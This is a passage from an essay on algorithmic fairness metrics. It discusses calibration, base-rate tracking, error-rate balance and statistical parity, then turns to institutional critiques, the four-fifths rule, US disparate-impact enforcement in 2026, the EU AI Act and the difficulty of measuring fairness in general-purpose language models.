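Each person in Hedden's example belongs to one room and has no other characteristics. Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that this simplification hides a serious problem. Real people belong to many groups, and a score can be calibrated within some of them but not others. The table adapts her example of people who all have a risk score of 8 out of 10. It shows the share of people who have the outcome in each of eight equally sized groups.

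| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since 80 per cent of people with a score of 8 have the outcome whether they are Black, white, 35 or 20 years old. It is not calibrated by sex, because the figure is 92.5 per cent for men and 67.5 per cent for women. The risk for Emily, a white woman aged 20, is 80 per cent if an official thinks of her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5 per cent if he thinks of her as a woman, and 70 per cent if he takes all three facts into account. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. The official can rely on calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if race is the right class for her, and Hu finds no argument for that assumption in the literature.

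Developers can check calibration in many overlapping groups at once, which Hu agrees may improve accuracy. But an imperfect system will always be miscalibrated for some group, such as the people it got wrong. Someone who knew the right class for each person could look up that person's risk directly and would not need calibration to protect against misreading the score.

A defender of calibration could instead make the weaker claim that learning a person's race gives an official no reason to read the score differently. This is true in Hu's example if the official knows nothing else about the person. Once he knows that the person is a woman, her race becomes informative, because 70 per cent of Black women with a score of 8 have the outcome, compared with 65 per cent of white women. For men with that score, the figures are 90 and 95 per cent.

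Hu still sees some use for calibration, which may help people find other kinds of unfairness and describes how a system performs for a group on average. But average performance does not help a person who gets the wrong score, and Hu argues that every other group metric has the same problem when used to support a claim about fairness to individuals. Calibration therefore loses the special status that Hedden's argument seemed to leave it.

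### Base-rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes a weaker criterion, base-rate tracking, which requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates. If the base rates are 50 and 20 per cent, the average scores should be 30 points apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the moral premise is that groups should be treated differently if and only if there is a real difference between them. *Reevaluating COMPAS* explains that Eva considers base-rate tracking at least a necessary condition of fairness. Eva also argues that the weaker form of calibration, which requires only that a score carry the same risk in each group, is not enough.

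Hu discusses the example Eva uses to show that fairness does not require calibration. In the example, an algorithm scores drivers from four equally sized groups solely by their credit record.

| | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young and old drivers have the same average risk and the same average score, so the algorithm satisfies base-rate tracking. It is not calibrated by age, because a score of 5 per cent indicates a higher risk for young drivers than for old ones, while a score of 10 per cent indicates a lower risk. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups because these discrepancies cancel out. Hu replies that this is no consolation to an old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a young driver whose risk is one and a half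 times as high. She also thinks it unfair to sort young drivers by credit records unrelated to their risk.

Because base-rate tracking concerns only averages, it permits extreme errors within groups. For example, a system could give a score of 100 per cent to 500 people in Group A and 200 in Group B, none of whom have the outcome, and a score of zero to everyone else. The average scores would match the base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, yet every high score would be wrong. Eva claims only that the condition is necessary, so the example does not refute that claim, but it shows how little the condition guarantees.

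Airport screening is a counterexample to the premise itself. Passengers are not equally likely to carry forbidden items, but everyone's bags are scanned, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people consider this fair. They may think it unfair to search members of a riskier group more thoroughly. Eva could answer that his criterion is about scores, and that security staff can estimate risks accurately while still scanning every bag. If so, the example refutes only the claim that people who pose different risks must be treated differently. But the criterion would then not determine how anyone should act on the estimates.

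Replacing calibration with base-rate tracking does not remove the conflict with equal error rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that base-rate tracking and equal error rates conflict except in trivial cases. Suppose people with the outcome have an average score of y in both groups, and people without it have an average score of x. The groups' overall averages then differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (y − x). Base-rate tracking requires them to differ by exactly the gap in base rates, so y − x must equal 1, which means perfect prediction.

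### Error rates and equal care

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do, which the evidence alone does not determine. In one of her examples, a doctor thinks it very unlikely that a baby has caught rabies from a bat but recommends treatment anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill. She should find John liable if Bill is suing him, but acquit him in a criminal trial, where a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal.

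Beliefs matter more than this contrast may suggest. A judge who overestimates the risk posed by one group will detain some of its members unjustifiably, even if she weighs the harms correctly. Hellman agrees that accurate beliefs are often important for deciding how to act, but she thinks fairness depends less on how accurate a test is for each group than on the direction of its errors. An exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's may give men marks that are too low or too high.

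Hellman therefore looks at the balance between the two kinds of error. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Airport security accepts the opposite balance and searches many harmless travellers to avoid missing a terrorist. A court that applied Blackstone's ratio to white defendants and the airport's to Black defendants would be discriminating, just as if it demanded less proof to convict Black defendants. COMPAS appears to do something similar. By ProPublica's counts, it wrongly flagged about three people for every two reoffenders it missed among Black defendants, but only about three for every four among white defendants.

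Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to another, rather than on each group's outcomes. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that people resent others who fail to show them goodwill. On this view, a Black defendant has reason to resent a court that is more willing to risk detaining him needlessly than it would be if he were white. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King measure this concern by the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treat a difference in that ratio between groups as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

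However, the ratio of false positives to false negatives can be misleading. In Hedden's example, the threshold is 0.5 for everyone, so the two errors get the same weight in both rooms. Yet room A has three false positives and one false negative, while room B has four of each. The ratio depends not only on the weight given to each error, but also on how many people fall on each side of the threshold and how close to it they are. Hellman accepts this, and considers unequal ratios a reason to suspect unfairness but not unfair in themselves.

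That suspicion should lead people to examine the data. Arrest records, for example, reflect police behaviour as well as crime. Hellman cites *Craig v. Boren*, a US Supreme Court case about a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state pointed to higher arrest rates for drunk driving among young men. Justice Brennan doubted the figures, partly because the police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home.

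A more direct test of equal care is to ask how many needless detentions a decision-maker would accept in each group to prevent one crime. The answer should determine each group's threshold, and it can differ between groups because an error can harm one group more than the other. Excessive bail, for instance, may be a greater burden on people who are already disadvantaged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Long argues that decision-makers should set different thresholds in such cases.

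Equal false positive rates need a separate argument. The best one concerns people who will not have the predicted outcome but have trouble proving it. A poor person who would repay a loan may live in a neighbourhood where many people default, and may have few of the features that usually identify a reliable borrower. The encyclopedia attributes this argument to David Gray Grant, who calls the problem "evidentiary unfairness". Unequal error rates can reveal it by showing that reliable people in one group are wrongly rejected more often because of what others in their group do.

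A demand for equal rates is also open to the levelling-down objection. Sune Holm argues in the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020) that it seems absurd if a fair algorithm is sometimes worse for some people and better for nobody. The evidentiary complaint is a reason to look for better evidence about poor borrowers, not to reject more reliable borrowers from richer neighbourhoods.

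Lazar and Stone avoid this objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it for that group without unreasonably harming predictions for advantaged groups. For example, several face recognition systems recognised dark-skinned women especially badly, and the researchers who discovered this blamed training data that included too few women and too few people with darker skin. Adding more photos of dark-skinned women could make such a system more accurate for them without making it worse for anyone else. A company that knowingly leaves the system unchanged is reinforcing an existing disadvantage.

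Lazar and Stone think this reason depends on actual social circumstances and need not hold in every imaginable world, so Hedden's rooms do not refute it. Even if the people in room B were a disadvantaged group, the method would pass Lazar and Stone's test, because the labels already give the best available prediction. Their condition is less precise than an error rate, because someone must decide which groups are disadvantaged and how great a loss to the others would be unreasonable. Overall accuracy also does not reveal the direction of the errors, which can matter more, as in Hellman's exam example.

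### Statistical parity and past injustice

Hedden describes statistical parity as widely rejected because even a perfect predictor violates it whenever base rates differ between groups. The best argument for it is that the measured difference should not count, either because the measurements are faulty or because injustice caused the difference.

Faulty measurement gives the stronger argument for selecting equal shares of men and women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who judges reliability by references from previous employers, who are quicker to call women unreliable than men for missing work. Suppose 20 per cent of both men and women are unreliable, but the references call 20 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women unreliable. A model trained on these references would reject more women, and selecting equal shares would undo the effect of the bias.

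This argument depends on the true rates being equal. If 25 per cent of the women were actually unreliable, only half of the recorded gap would be false, and the argument would support correcting only that half. Even equal base rates do not strictly require equal shares, since Hedden's method predicts heads for 60 per cent of room A and 50 per cent of room B without any measurement error. Statistical parity is therefore a sensible approximation when there is good reason to believe that the groups are alike and the records are biased.

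In other cases the records are accurate but the world is unjust. Past discrimination has left the average Black American with less wealth than the average white American, so a bank that predicts repayment correctly will reject more Black applicants. In later work that the encyclopedia discusses, Hellman argues that the bank compounds the earlier injustice, and that this gives it a moral reason to act differently, though other reasons may outweigh that one. In an abstract for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, Ben Eidelson observes that this concern grows as predictions become more accurate, because a more accurate system picks up more of the existing injustice. He doubts that the bank wrongs the individual applicant by compounding an injustice done to her, and worries more that such decisions will sustain patterns of inequality.

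Both arguments support lending to more people in the disadvantaged group, but neither implies that the bank must lend to exactly the same share of each group. Hedden would often prefer to address the inequality elsewhere, for example through taxes or reparations. He compares the problem to charging drivers for using busy roads, which costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. A government could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax. He recognises that developers usually cannot change taxes and that the better policy may be politically impossible, in which case changing the algorithm may be the best remaining option.

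The premise fails when a difference is real and no injustice caused it. If a disease is more common among old people, treating equal shares of old and young people would leave more of the old without the care they need. Statistical parity can be the wrong response even when the premise is true. Suppose unjust housing conditions have made lung disease more common in one group. A screening system that referred equal shares of each group for treatment would deny care to some of the people the injustice made ill. Past injustice supports parity only when following the measured difference would disadvantage its victims further.

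### Fair equality of chances

What a flag does to people also determines the metric in a principle from Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. An earlier summary in the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness abstracts defines it. People who are equal in the features that justify an outcome must have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their morally irrelevant traits. With G as the group, the principle can take this form:

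P(benefit or harm | justifying feature, G = a) = P(benefit or harm | justifying feature, G = b).

The choice of metric depends on what counts as the harm and what would justify it. In a welfare investigation, the decision to investigate is the harm, and whether it is justified depends on whether the applicant's papers are in order. The appropriate metric is then equalized odds, which requires that among applicants whose papers are in order, every group faces the same chance of investigation, and likewise among applicants whose papers are not.

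In insurance, the roles can be reversed. The insurer's decision puts a customer in a premium band, and the benefit is a payout if she has an accident. If paying a certain premium justifies a certain level of cover, customers in the same band should have the same chance of a payout in every group. This has the form of predictive parity, because it compares outcomes across groups for people given the same decision. If no feature justifies treating people differently, as in a lottery for places at a popular school, everyone should have the same chance, which is statistical parity.

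Loi and colleagues can therefore explain why different metrics seem right in different settings without treating fairness itself as inconsistent. But people may disagree about what justifies a decision within a single setting, and the dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica was partly about this. If the risk indicated by the evidence justifies detaining someone, the principle requires equal treatment for people with equal risk, which a single threshold on calibrated scores provides. If only the person's actual conduct can justify detention, the principle requires equalized odds. The principle identifies what the two sides disagree about, but it does not settle who is right.

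### The same standard for algorithms and people

We can test a premise by asking whether people accept it when no algorithm is involved. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a hiring committee that assesses 500 men and 500 women. Past sexism kept women from gaining relevant experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. For both sexes, the committee correctly judges 90 per cent of qualified applicants and 90 per cent of unqualified applicants.

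| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Share of those judged qualified who are | 84% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |

An audit study that varied only the applicants' sex would find no bias here, but a judgment of "qualified" is much more reliable for men. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would see no unfairness to men that the committee should correct. He concludes that three claims cannot all be true: that a lack of calibration is not unfair in hiring, that hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect, and that a lack of calibration is unfair in sentencing.

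He defends the first claim by supposing that the committee gives every man five extra points. A man judged qualified could still be more likely to be qualified than a woman judged qualified. If that were unfair, men could complain of bias against them in a process that openly favours them. He then looks for a difference between hiring and sentencing that would defeat the second claim by explaining why calibration should matter in only one of them. He considers the use of a formula, the contrast between harm and benefit, the kind of evidence and the role of the state, and finds that none of them does. For example, if a computer and a committee reached the same verdict on every applicant, it would be strange for only the computer's verdicts to be unfair.

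That leaves the third claim. Long had argued that a Black defendant whom COMPAS wrongly flags has no reason to wish he were white, because COMPAS does not use race and would have given him the same score if nothing but his race had changed. Lippert-Rasmussen applies this reasoning to an unqualified man whom the committee rejects. If he had been an unqualified woman, his chance of being accepted by mistake would still have been 10 per cent. If Long's argument shows that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, it shows the same about a lack of calibration. Both versions of the argument imagine changing a person's race or sex and nothing else, which some philosophers think is impossible because race and sex consist partly of the social circumstances that come with them.

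The hiring example is less damaging to Hedden than it first appears, because the committee gives a yes-or-no verdict and the example therefore violates predictive parity, which Hedden had already rejected. To turn it into a counterexample to calibration, suppose the committee writes a probability beside each name. Overall, 69 per cent of the people it judges qualified are qualified, so it writes 69 per cent for all of them. That figure is far too low for the men and far too high for the women. Hedden would say the committee now seems to be treating men differently because of their sex, but Lippert-Rasmussen points out that the committee has ignored their sex and could calibrate the scores only by taking sex into account.

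In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) is confident that the same standard of fairness should apply to algorithmic and non-algorithmic decisions, but he is less sure what that standard is. He allows that it may be neither calibration nor equal error rates. His comparison still means that anyone who defends a metric for algorithms must either apply it to committees, judges and caseworkers as well or explain why they should be treated differently.

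### What is impossible now and what may become possible

Hedden treats the conflict between metrics as a reason to reject most of them as requirements. Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, questions whether accepting the premises behind two conflicting metrics means concluding that fairness is impossible. The paper distinguishes what is feasible now from what may become feasible over time. The theorems apply only while base rates differ, and people can work together to remove the inequalities behind those differences.

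Partial progress would help too. If better housing and schooling reduced Group A's base rate from 50 to 30 per cent, and the original system kept the same PPV and false negative rate, the group's false positive rate would fall from 20 to about 8.6 per cent. The gap between the two groups' false positive rates would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than 4, without any change to the fairness of the algorithm's design.

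Sahlgren calls this argument cautiously optimistic, and caution is appropriate. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy both conditions but do not guarantee it, as Hedden's example of the two rooms shows. Some differences, such as those between the health of young and old people, may never disappear. A developer who has to set a threshold this year cannot wait for society to change, so she still needs a premise on which to base her choice.

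### Two premises applied to Groups A and B

Suppose a developer applies two of these arguments, equal evidence and equal care, to Groups A and B. The original system has equal positive predictive values (PPVs) and equal false negative rates for the two groups. The correction makes both the false positive and false negative rates equal by wrongly flagging 160 people in Group B instead of 40.

| | Original system: A, B | After the correction: A, B |
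|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who have the outcome | 80%, 80% | 80%, 50% |
| Unflagged people who have the outcome | 20%, 5% | 20%, 6% |
| False positives for each false negative | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 1, 0.25 | 1, 1 |

The equal evidence argument only partly supports the original system. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but the absence of a flag is not, because an unflagged person in Group A is four times as likely to have the outcome as an unflagged person in the other group. An official who acts only on flags can treat flagged people the same way in both groups. An official who also relies on the absence of a flag, for example to approve an application without further checks, would have a reason to consider the person's group.

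Equal care seems to support either the original or the corrected system, depending on how the developer measures it. If she counts people, the ratio of false positives to false negatives is the same for both groups in the original system. If she instead divides one error rate by the other, the result is the same for both groups only in the corrected system. Hellman defines her measure with rates, though Blackstone's ratio of ten guilty people to one innocent person compares numbers of people.

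The question is easier to answer from the premise than from either ratio. The correction flags 120 more people in Group B who do not have the outcome, and no more people who do. If a flag leads to a home visit and a demand for bank statements, nobody who cared about those 120 people would impose this on them just to make two percentages match. If a flag leads to an offer of help that they would welcome, they benefit from the error, and concern for them is no reason to object.

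## Arguments for looking to institutions and law instead of metrics

A legislature, agency or employer, rather than the engineer who sets the threshold, usually decides whether flagging someone leads to a home visit or an offer of support. It also decides who can appeal and whether to predict the outcome at all. Some critics conclude that fairness is a property of decisions, organisations and public rules, so a statistic about an algorithm is the wrong thing to target. They argue that a conscientious developer can't solve the problem either, because she doesn't make the most important choices.

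### Whether an algorithm can be fair

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, distinguishes two questions people might mean when they ask whether algorithms can be fair. One is about an algorithm's statistical properties, and it can be answered, but the answer reveals little about what happens to people. Whether the whole decision-making system is fair matters a great deal, but nobody can determine that by examining the algorithm. Narayanan calls it a category error to judge the system by the algorithm's statistics, because only the whole system can be fair.

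One of his examples comes from Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants after courts introduced risk assessments. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because of the scores themselves. Within any one county, the two groups gained about equally. Error rates calculated from the scores would not reveal the overall difference. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 white and 200 Black defendants appear in rural courts, and 200 white and 800 Black defendants in urban ones. If the release rate rises by 20 percentage points in rural courts and 5 in urban courts, it rises by 17 points for white defendants overall and by 8 for Black defendants.

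Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Even with equal error rates, courts would still have been jailing people for what they might do, based on a score that was hard to understand or challenge.

Narayanan's most damaging example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers test whether the products predict job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool, Retorio, gave the same applicant a much higher score when they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Such a tool could treat every group equally and still be worthless. Narayanan thinks it would also demean applicants by making them perform for a machine. *Beyond bias and discrimination* (Giovanola and Tiribelli, 2022) similarly argues that fairness includes respect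 for persons as well as the absence of bias. Employers mostly use these tools to hire for low-paid work such as retail and call centres. A metric that compares groups within one system cannot measure this unequal burden, because applicants for better-paid jobs never enter the system.

In other cases people lack a right to an explanation or an appeal. Dutch authorities used an automated system in the 2010s to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Other disagreements are political. In 2016 white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan holds that no definition of fairness can settle how far a company should go to offset a history of segregation, and that the question belongs to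 democratic politics.

These examples show that a good statistic is not enough to make a system fair. Statistics are still relevant, because a biased component can make a system unfair. Narayanan himself lists cases in which finding a biased component led to a remedy, including a CV screener that Amazon scrapped because of its gender bias. He and his co-authors on a fairness textbook regard metrics as diagnostics that can alert people to discrimination, but object to using them as constraints that a system must satisfy. The phrase "category error" suggests that algorithm and system are more separate than his position requires.

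He also wants more measurement of some things. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. They concluded from the answers that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify them. Measurements like this help in deciding whether to detain people based on risk at all, a question that comparing two groups' error rates doesn't address.

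### From the theorem to reform

In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) object to the name "impossibility of fairness". The theorems rule out a balance among particular group statistics, and Green and Hu argue that calling this the impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They fear that the name encourages resignation, because if no option can be fair, each may seem as legitimate as any other. In their view, the theorems show that there are no easy answers but leave open whether there are right ones.

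Fairness metrics leave out a good deal. COMPAS made many mistakes about both Black and white defendants, and comparing the groups overlooks the mistakes they share. Sentencing is also meant to deter crime, rehabilitate offenders, punish them justly and keep dangerous people off the streets. Only the last of these aims has data suited to machine learning, namely reoffending records. A judge who receives a risk score may therefore give that aim more weight, which could change sentencing policy without any debate.

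This argument corrects a slogan but does not refute the theorem. A court that keeps detaining people by predicted risk still faces the mathematical conflict between fairness metrics, however well it understands the history behind the figures. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) proposes changing the circumstances that make this conflict matter. He argues that it is most troubling when oppression has made an attribute more common in one group and an institution then punishes people for having it. Reformers can reduce the inequality that comes before the decision (the relational response) or the harm that follows it (the structural response).

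Both responses would reduce the disparity between the groups. In the earlier sentencing example, the average penalty for people who did not reoffend was 1.8 months longer in Group A than in Group B. Cutting the maximum penalty from twelve months to two would reduce the difference to 0.3 months, even with the same scores. Keeping the twelve-month maximum but lowering Group A's base rate from 50 to 30 per cent would reduce it to about 0.4 months. Both reforms together would reduce it to about two days.

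In Green's method, reformers begin by asking, before anyone builds a model, whether a disparity in the data reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision will make that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, he accepts the ordinary methods of algorithmic fairness. He thinks both are true of American pretrial detention, because discrimination has left Black defendants with a higher measured risk, and detention deprives people of their freedom and often of later employment.

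The next step is to look for reforms. Better access to education, welfare and housing can reduce crime. Courts can also detain fewer people, and Green reports that reoffending did not rise in several places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. He considers what an algorithm could contribute only after looking at such reforms. It might help to clear old criminal records or identify defendants who need support, but sometimes nobody should build one.

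In Amsterdam, the same steps might have led the city to ask why more non-Dutch applications contained errors. If the forms were hard to follow in a second language, it could have rewritten them, replaced some investigations with a phone call, and used a model to spot incomplete applications before treating anyone as a suspect.

Green's approach still doesn't fully escape the theorem. Raghavan points out in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that a model that predicts who needs support will also be miscalibrated or have unequal error rates when base rates differ. The disparity matters less because people who are flagged get help, though people the model misses may disagree. Raghavan adds that governments can debate democratically which hierarchies to address, whereas a private company may lack both the expertise and the incentive. Green's approach also requires powers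 that most developers lack, since an engineer at a software vendor can refuse to build a risk score but can't rewrite bail laws.

### Why institutions need measurements

A city has to find out that a system is unjust before it can reform it. Raghavan grants that no metric can certify a system as fair, but argues that metrics can detect serious unfairness. Narayanan's own account of Amazon's delivery areas depends on a comparison between two groups, and Green suggests using evaluations such as ProPublica's to build support for structural reform. Narayanan also observes that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in the scattered decisions of many officials, so an institution that stopped measuring its software would give up one of the few advantages software has over those officials.

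Institutions can also decide to stop measuring. Since 1966 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has required large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category each year. It used the figures to look for signs of discrimination. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (2026), the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to end the requirement. This will make disparities in hiring harder for the agency to find.

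### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule in employment law is the best-known example of a public body expressing fairness as a number. It sets a threshold for each group's selection rate at 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

Suppose an employer uses software to screen 200 white and 100 Black applicants. The table gives the result and three ways to change it.

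| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screener | 120 of 200 (60%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 75% |
| Pass three more Black applicants | 120 of 200 (60%) | 48 of 100 (48%) | 80% |
| Reject eight more white applicants | 112 of 200 (56%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 80% |
| Stop marking down long commutes | 118 of 200 (59%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 85% |

The original screener fails the test, and the other three versions pass. Rejecting eight more white applicants is levelling down. Passing three more Black applicants because of their race is itself illegal discrimination. Dropping the commute rule changes the standard for everybody and makes the employer consider whether living near the office is relevant to the job.

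The ratio is a relaxed form of statistical parity, so it needs no data on who would have done the job well, but it is crude. If the employer passes 98 per cent of white applicants and 90 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio is a comfortable 92 per cent, although Black applicants are five times as likely to be rejected. The ratio is also unstable in small groups. If 5 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants pass, it is 60 per cent, and one more Black applicant passing would raise it to 80 per cent. Agencies and courts therefore also consider whether chance could explain a gap.

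Failing the test does not by itself make an employer liable. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination, sets out three steps for a claim of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice falls more heavily on one group. The worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. The law thus uses the number much as Narayanan wants metrics to be used, to identify a practice that the employer must then justify by the needs of the job.

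This also addresses his complaint about bias audits that never test whether a product works. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the central legal question for any screening device, including software that scores CVs, is whether it measures what the job requires.

An employer can be liable for discrimination it did not intend. *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) established disparate-impact claims. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because the requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no significant relation to job performance.

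### American enforcement in late 2026

The federal government now opposes this approach. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written for the EEOC that declares the Guidelines unconstitutional. The opinion mainly argues that because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to adjust the results by race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters did best. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by doing so.

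The Office of Legal Counsel would use disparities only to uncover likely intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. It could probably defend the commute rule in the example above by saying, without any data, that people who live nearby are more punctual. The Justice Department says that differences in results between groups do not by themselves make an employer's use of aptitude tests, criminal-background checks or SAT scores a violation of Title VII.

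The opinion also applies to bias mitigation, because it holds that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that reasoning, an employer who dropped the commute rule to raise the ratio might be breaking the law, but one who dropped it because it was useless would not be.

Former agency leaders have disputed the opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the Justice Department relies heavily on a concurrence in the New Haven case that no other justice joined. They also reject the presumption that selection procedures are job-related. That presumption is hard to reconcile with the statute, which Congress amended in 1991 to make employers prove that their procedures are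 job-related.

An opinion of this kind guides federal agencies, but it does not bind courts or repeal a statute. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact because liability will outlast the Guidelines. Federal enforcement has nevertheless retreated on several fronts:

- The Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of federal funds in December 2025.
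- The federal personnel office dropped the Guidelines from its own regulations on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.
- The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.
- The EEOC's enforcement plan puts intentional discrimination first, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action Guidelines*.

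The EEOC is also withdrawing from the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the agency had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency expects to issue a final rule in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027, but had not issued one at the time of writing. Other agencies could keep applying the Guidelines.

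The Supreme Court may also change what statistical evidence discrimination claims require. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports on a suit by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, who say the district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to favour Black and Latino children over Asian American children. A court dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. A ruling that it need not would give a policy's purpose more weight relative to its outcomes.

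### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses bias through documented procedures. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and public benefits, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take steps to mitigate those biases. The Act allows them, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they cannot otherwise find and correct bias. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

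Article 10 contains no counterpart to the four-fifths rule. Two providers could examine the same data, choose conflicting metrics and both claim to have complied. An inspector can check that they did the work and recorded it, but the Act sets no figure for judging the result. Narayanan credits the Act with a comprehensive approach to accountability but leaves open whether it will produce more than "compliance theater".

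### General-purpose language models

All the metrics discussed so far assume a system that makes one kind of decision about a definite set of people. A general-purpose language model doesn't fit this description, since one person may ask it for a reference letter and another for an explanation of a diagnosis. A false positive rate requires an outcome that either happens or doesn't, and a reference letter has none. The developer does not know who will use the model or for what, so there is no fixed population from which to calculate a base rate. The relevant group is also unclear, because it could be the group of the person typing or of the person the text describes.

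The usual fairness metrics can be applied again once an organisation uses the model for a single task. An employer who uses it to sort CVs, for example, can apply the four-fifths rule to the results. But the ratio then depends on that employer's instructions, applicants and cut-off as well as on the model. The same model might produce a ratio of 75 per cent at one company and 95 per cent at another, so its developer could not truthfully report either figure as the fairness of the model.

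Developers often turn to benchmarks, which supply standard questions and a way to score the answers, with the outcome and population already chosen. Ricky Mouser, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that anyone chooses benchmarks for good moral reasons. In *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, on the Blog of the APA, he argues that researchers look for popular papers and try to beat their scores, so some fairness metrics succeed for "socially random reasons". Each metric counts some things and leaves out others, so adopting one settles a moral trade-off before regulators or ethicists are involved.

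When there is no outcome to measure, a tester can use the method of an audit study, changing only the name in a request and comparing the replies. The tester still has to decide which requests matter, and that depends on where people use the model.

Narayanan imagines systems, probably built partly from language models, that would handle all of an applicant's dealings with an agency, including explanations, corrections to records and some appeals. He argues that researchers could not assess the fairness of these systems from the algorithm's statistical properties alone and would have to study how the systems interact with applicants. For example, two welfare applicants might receive the same decision, while only the one who writes fluent Dutch gets a clear enough explanation to contest it.

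### Criteria that outsiders can check

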